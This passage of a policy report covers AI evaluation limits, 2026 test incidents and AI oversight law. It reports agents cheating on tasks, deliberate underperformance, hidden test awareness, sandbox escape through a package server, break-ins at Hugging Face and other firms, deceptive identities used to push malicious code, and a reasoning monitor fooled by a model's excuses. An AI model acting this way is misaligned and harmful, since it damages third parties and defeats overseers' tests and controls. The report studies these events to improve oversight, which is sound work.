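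METR ran into a much worse case in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, all from the same runs:

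| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. None of the three rules for scoring runs in which the agent cheated is clearly correct. Counting such a run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

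The first rule comes closest to giving a lower bound, but METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than what the test was supposed to provide.

### Models that recognise a test

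A model has evaluation awareness if it can distinguish a test from real use. It may then behave differently in the test, and the evaluator may not notice.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked which kind each one was. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

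Li and colleagues asked the models the question directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also had to assume the models answered honestly, an assumption nobody has tested. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble what a company's customers type.

Models differ in how often they say they suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test"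 would have found fewer in the newer model, although it was better at spotting tests.

A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on the situation they believed they were in. It also cites a finding that models which voice their awareness don't behave very differently as a result. However, O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. The note makes this case artificial, but the experiment shows that a current kind of model can deliberately underperform without being told to.

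A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens only its failures as evidence about capability. An agent that breaks into the simulated company has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the company was real. Awareness casts much more doubt on claims about propensity, because these usually rest on a model having behaved well.

Suppose an evaluator leaves a forbidden password within reach in 100 runs, and the agent never uses it. By the formula, the agent would use it at most 3% of the time. Now suppose that the agent recognised the test in 80 of those runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 20 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to 14%. If it recognised the test in all 100, there is no bound. This is a bad case, and the evidence on compliance suggests that many models are far from it. But the evaluator seldom knows which runs to leave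 out, so a clean record shows only that the model behaves well when it may suspect a test.

Li and colleagues note that a test can also overstate how badly a model behaves, because the model might behave worse if it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real. They recommend that evaluators publish, alongside each result, a measure of how easily the test can be recognised as a test.

### What tests are still good for

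Kaur thinks testing is worthwhile despite these limits, and her figures support her for common kinds of harm. Suppose a model answers none of the 520 harmful prompts in a benchmark. That result favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1. But it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is close to no evidence. A clean result is therefore useful for frequent faults but nearly worthless for rare catastrophes, and testers can work out which case applies before paying for the test.

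A lower bound on an agent's capability is also enough for some decisions. If an agent has taken over a simulated network without cheating, the developer has a reason to strengthen its safeguards, whether or not a bigger budget would have produced something worse. But if the agent fails, the developer needs much more evidence than that failure to justify doing without safeguards.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations the institute has run since November 2023. A series like this can show that models are improving even if every score is too low, as long as the tests stay much the same. I would trust the direction of such a trend more than its speed, because the measured speed changed so much when AISI raised the token budget.

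### What a report must state before anyone can compare it

Suppose one country's government announces that its institute tested a model and the model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs. A developer in another country announces that its model "was tested" and scored 0%. The institute may have allowed 100 million tokens per run with the safeguards off, while the developer made five runs of 2 million tokens each with the safeguards on. The two announcements would then not show which model is more dangerous, even though the 0% score makes the second sound safer.

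A difference in test results could come from the token budget alone. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the whole curve of success against computation, and to compare models only at equal budgets.

A reader also needs the number of runs and the rule for combining them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' practices differ. In the reports it examined, Anthropic gave its model 30 tries at each task, and Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 tries, depending on the difficulty. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try will solve a task at least once 79% of the time with 30 tries, but only 23% with 5. A "0%" reported without the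 number of runs is even harder to interpret, since it could mean no successes in five tries or a small success rate rounded down.

Which users a test result applies to depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. In one 2026 exercise, AISI turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, conditions that ordinary customers don't get. A country that publishes only results obtained with the classifiers on will appear to have less dangerous models.

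A model's name isn't enough to identify which version was tested. Weeks after Mythos Preview failed on the "Cooling Tower" range, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions are called Mythos Preview, but the earlier result applies only to the older weights.

A test report should say who ran the test and who could stop its publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The report should also give the evaluator's rule for scoring cheating, because changing that rule moved the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11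 hours to over 270.

Models are easiest to compare when one evaluator runs the same tests on all of them. AISI could estimate in 2026 that the best open-weight models, including Chinese ones, trailed frontier closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months because it had run its own tests on both. Governments that test jointly can get some of this benefit by agreeing on the settings beforehand. A law that only requires a developer to "test" its model specifies none of these settings, so the developer could comply with five short runs with the safeguards on.

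## Tests in 2026 that affected real systems

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked computers and people outside the tests. The testers had made different mistakes. OpenAI's agents got through a boundary that the company had built to keep them off the internet. Anthropic's models should have had a similar boundary, but a contractor's machines were online by mistake. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. A stronger sandbox would therefore have done little for AISI, though it would have helped OpenAI.

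### Agents get through OpenAI's boundary

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with the models' classifiers switched off. Each run had its own container with no direct route to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that stored software packages and could fetch new ones. The agents got out of the sandbox through that server. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the problem to a spreadsheet exercise in May.

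On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed, but it happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, which was also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had read on the board.

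OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it failed, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found, reported one to the manufacturer and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

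Agents had regained internet access by 8 July through a previously unknown flaw. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Agents in several runs then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help with their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into its production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of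 machines in less than 13 hours. The agents also copied some private data into public repositories and stored what they collected in an account on another company's service.

A research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It had taken nine days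 from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible.

### A missing boundary in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. All six took place in environments from Irregular, an outside contractor. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

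Each test was a capture-the-flag task. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

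The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed this fourth incident. It also added to the account of the Opus 4.7 attack, in which the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

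Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about the transcripts Anthropic kept, although it depends on a Claude model judging other Claude models' work.

The very low rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it can reach real systems. The total presumably includes many runs in which the model solved its task without ever looking outside the test environment. The search that produced the figure also missed the January case.

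A contractor that works for several developers can repeat one mistake in all their tests. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has also had incidents involving Irregular and AISI, which it described as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have also reported misbehaving agents.

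### Internet access left on at AISI

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, one old and one new. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where other AI tools might read them.

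One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Nine of the 10 runs must have involved Mythos 5, which is about a fifth of its 43 runs. Because the runs influenced one another, and AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent, this fraction is a poor estimate of how often a Mythos 5 agent would do the same without other agents' messages to find.

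AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases this depended on an alert person, and no technical barrier would have prevented harm if that person had missed the problem.

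AISI stresses that no agent escaped. The agents ran in virtual machines and did not try to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems, and their internet access was intentional. The isolation from the host therefore worked, but the maintainer still had to deal with the agent's fake identities.

### How the news travelled

The cases differ most in how long the testers took to find out:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
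|---|---|---|---|
| State of the boundary | Agents broke through it | Missing by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Main harm | Break-in at Hugging Face, with private data and code taken | Break-ins at several organisations, with data taken and records deleted | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, reading old transcripts | AISI's security monitoring |
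| Time until the tester understood | 9 days | Up to about 7 months | 3 days |
| Whom the tester told | Hugging Face, the maker of the package server, then the public | Irregular and the affected organisations, then the public | GitHub and affected users, then the public |

The discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic each depended on another company's disclosure. Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI something to compare with its own evidence, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check for incidents of its own. The organisations that Anthropic's models had attacked had not raised the alarm, so those incidents might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

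These organisations also face closer scrutiny than most. They have security teams, journalists follow them, and METR had agreed or was preparing to examine all three cases. A developer that keeps no transcripts, or never rereads them, could have had similar accidents without knowing. The lack of reports from other companies and countries is therefore weak evidence that their tests are safer.

The tests crossed national borders. AISI, a British institute, was running American companies' models, and its agents acted on an American platform. Testers notified the affected parties directly, which is slow when they can't find the right person. The third organisation in Anthropic's July report still hadn't been informed three days after Anthropic began trying to reach it.

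The published accounts would do little to help a government protect its own organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from its tests and internal use. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that should have required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but a foreign regulator cannot tell whether any of them were in its country unless Anthropic or the organisation tells it.

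### Misconfiguration or misbehaviour?

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developer intends. By this account, the models had been misled about their situation and had attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their chain of thought, and it now thought their reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue.

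Some of the evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Clearer evidence that its environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the original run, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run.

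Resampling also cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July, Anthropic's observation that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted that model from various points in its run, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the test machine could reach it. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A clearer prompt might well have prevented that incident, but Mythos 5 would have needed much stronger evidence to stop.

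It is hard to say that Anthropic's models disobeyed their instructions. The prompts wrongly described the models as having no internet access, but did not forbid using it or specify which systems were off limits. But the models went beyond what the testers wanted and what a sensible person would have thought acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register the email address it needed to upload the package.

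AISI's case is also mixed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed this instruction. But it adds that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also cannot say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

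The case that an agent misbehaved is strongest at OpenAI, where network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online and the agent went around them. Such a block clearly shows what the tester wants, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." Hugging Face took a milder view of the agent's purpose. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write its report on the incident, said his biggest takeaway was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The two views are compatible, since an agent can do serious damage while pursuing only a high test score.

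OpenAI had also made the break-in easier. It gave many agents the same credentials for the package server, let the June run continue, and restarted the tests two days after it found the server compromised.

Faulty set-ups can even produce misbehaving models. OpenAI trained its research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access, so the model may have learned in training some of what it later did in testing. Anthropic tested a related idea by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments that all let it score well by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

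That experiment used an unusually bad set of training environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action. It shows that flawed training can cause this sort of behaviour, but not how much such training contributed to what happened in July. Anthropic claims only that it probably played some part.

Misconfigured test environments gave the agents access to real systems, and many of the agents then misbehaved by carrying on. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and that the model should behave properly even when the seal fails. Both aims are reasonable, but testers don't yet know how to guarantee a model's restraint, while they do know how to disconnect a machine. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful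 about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package server from the environment. It also required its research containers to run inside small virtual machines and at first cut off all their outgoing traffic. By 23 July it had reported that all jobs using the research model's family were shut down, but it found another copy still running and closed it on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training the research model and models derived from it. It says it will allow work to restart case by case, with restrictions and monitoring. For the longer term, OpenAI plans tighter network controls, regular automated security tests, monitoring of agents' chains of thought and a central team for handling incidents.

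Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a monitor that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its cyber tests, but some training environments still needed a manual review.

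Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt what is off limits, as an instruction and not as a description.
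- Monitor the model throughout, and end the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

Checking the connection would have caught the mistake in Irregular's environments, and checking that the task has a solution would have removed some of the pressure on the agents at OpenAI and AISI. The practices apply to Irregular if it tests such models again. Irregular helped Anthropic with its July review and was also carrying out its own investigation.

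Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of the incidents, with mixed results. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Testers who rely on an AI monitor may therefore need one that judges an agent's actions without relying on the agent's explanation of them.

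In August, AISI promised to make testers justify internet access in its cyber ranges each time. It also promised finer control over which sites agents can reach, monitoring during tests, and checks that the intended solution works. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work still to do, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. It also moved one kind of risky test into simulation. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

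### Testing whether a model will stay inside

Even with better containment, a developer doesn't know what a model would do if it found another gap. In November Anthropic published a test of this, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The test gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The flaw is easy to find because the test measures willingness to escape rather than skill. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the first, so an agent that gets out doesn't reach real systems.

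Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes. Some tasks cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. The prompts may urge the agent to search thoroughly or stress that the task is urgent, but they never give it permission to leave. Researchers counted how often the agent looked or reached outside the sandbox, and how often it used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

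Four recent models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but this kind of misuse occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but can't fully explain it. The company also cautions that the rates do not estimate how often this happens in real use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026).

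The four recent models behaved best, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test, doing so in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Even if all the recent models' misuse occurred in scenarios where they voiced no suspicion, which make up at least a third of the total, the misuse rate there would be below 5%. That is well under Mythos 5.1's overall rate, so voiced suspicion can't explain the whole improvement. Suspicion that a model doesn't write down could explain more of it, but nobody knows how common that is.

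Siren's most useful result may be that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by between 68% and 96% when researchers described the sandbox to the model and gave it six rules, such as not using credentials unrelated to the task. For the recent models, attempts dropped to about 2% of scenarios or less, but Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter. Writing down the rules takes almost no effort and might have helped in July, but on these figures it would have been a poor substitute for disconnecting the machines running Mythos 5.

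### Who can check the repairs

Most of the repairs are public in outline. Independent checking has gone much less far, and it has concentrated on what happened, with little attention so far to whether the repairs work:

| Repair | What outsiders have examined | Who can insist on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new containment and monitoring | CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate findings about the incident; METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour | OpenAI |
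| Anthropic's monitors and stronger isolation | METR has an agreement to investigate the four incidents | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's practices for outside testers | The testers check their own set-ups | Anthropic, which can withhold its models |
| AISI's network controls and live monitoring | AISI planned a METR review, but had not settled its scope in August | AISI |
| Siren | Anthropic runs it on its own models before release | Anthropic |

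The scope of a review can matter as much as the reviewer's independence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis could therefore examine how the agents cooperated and attacked Hugging Face, but not the May message board, the decision to let the June run continue or the late discovery on 20 July. For those events, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account, which is detailed and often unflattering to the company.

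METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

Anthropic's conditions for outside testers come closest to being binding, since a tester that rejects them can lose access to the unreleased model. However, these conditions only create obligations to Anthropic and don't commit the company to anything towards the public. The other measures are promises each organisation made about its own conduct and can revise. Whether the law requires any of these measures depends on the jurisdiction.

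One proposal is to treat AI test sites like laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Those laboratories follow one of four biosafety levels, which set equipment and procedures according to the danger of the work. A similar system for AI would set the necessary isolation before a test begins, require several barriers and have someone outside the project inspect them. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. At OpenAI, an outside inspector with the power to keep the tests paused might have asked more questions before they restarted on 7 July.

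The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows roughly how dangerous a microbe is before it chooses the containment level, whereas many AI tests are meant to find out how dangerous the model is. Testers could assume the worst until they have results, but this would make tests slower and less realistic. An AI agent may also look for flaws in its barriers and leave notes for later agents, which a microbe doesn't do, so barriers that suit a laboratory may be too weak for an agent.

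It is also hard to decide which work should count as dangerous. A scheme limited to hacking tests would have covered ExploitGym but not the training run on 8 May, when an agent first tried to get through the package server because it needed files for a spreadsheet.

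## What the law requires in different jurisdictions

Leaving China aside, in December 2026 only the European Union had a law that made developers of the most capable models test them and report serious incidents, with fines for failing to do either. The United States and the United Kingdom have the best-known government testers, but neither has a national law obliging a company to hand over a model. For nine jurisdictions, the five questions about oversight have these answers:

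| Jurisdiction | Duty to test? | Independent tester? | Access on demand? | Duty to report incidents? | Power to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes, when the AI Office decides to evaluate | Yes, but mainly after release | Yes | Yes |
| United States (federal) | No | Yes, CAISI | No, by agreement | No | No |
| California | In part | No | No | Yes, for a narrow class | Yes, fines |
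| New York (from January 2027) | In part | No | No | Yes, for a narrow class | Yes, fines |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, AISI | No, by agreement | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | A safety institute | No | No | In part |
| Japan | Only for sales to government | A safety institute | No, by agreement | No | Only over its own suppliers |
| Singapore | No | The government has promised to test | No | No | No |
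| South Africa | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the nine jurisdictions in the table has a clear yes on all five questions, so by that strict standard oversight is weak in all of them. The EU falls short only on when its tester gets access.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave). They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", which doesn't specify a number of days.

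The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025. Its list of risks includes major accidents, loss of control, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), signatories also agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. A provider may use the Code to show that it complies, but only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amending law also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to all providers. A company that refuses to sign still has the Article 55 duties, but it can propose its own way of meeting them.

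Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fining providers, since 2 August 2026. Article 92 also lets the AI Office request access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through experts it appoints. The Office has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. But the Office supervises models already on the market. The Act does not require an outside test before release, and a provider can meet its own duty with tests that it designs, runs and grades.

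Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will use these powers against a large American company. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and the EU has already delayed other parts of the Act.

### The United States

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026).

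California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release.

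The table lists California's duty to test as "in part" because the developer decides what its framework contains. A company could promise to run only a few tests and then run only those. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the results and then tries to check the claims. The checking is undeveloped, and the report says California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

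New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the final version uses California's definition instead. Illinois has adopted a similar law that also requires audits. An audit checks an existing claim, while a capability test produces new evidence about the model. An Illinois auditor could therefore catch a company that ignores its own framework, but the audit would not strengthen a weak framework.

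In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the change removed important testing requirements. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to reintroduce it.

The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws for much of the past year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as invalid where it conflicts with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

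The main candidate for a federal statute is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found "an imminent catastrophic risk". That would be a much stronger power than any state has.

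As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but the Republican president can veto bills they pass.

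Until a bill passes, federal testing depends on developers' consent. CAISI examines models under voluntary agreements, focusing on national-security risks. The White House has also asked frontier companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what would make a model fail.

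On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on frontier AI. AISI has no legal mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. In an opinion piece for CEPA, an American think tank, Marta Granados Hernández lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that let AISI test models before release.

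She cites OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of what this achieves. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and she reports that all were fixed before the model came out. (She wrote the piece as a Google-sponsored policy fellow, and Google is one of the companies AISI tests.) If her account is right, the arrangement did what a good law would have done in that case. But AISI could not make a company delay a release if the company disagreed with the finding or had already announced a date.

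### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such states and the EU in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, up to 30 July 2026, and asked an outside expert to check each jurisdiction. Unlike most trackers of AI law, they recorded the absence of a rule as a finding.

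The study covers four areas:

- assessment of systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole sector or society
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, with any arrangements for noticing a breach
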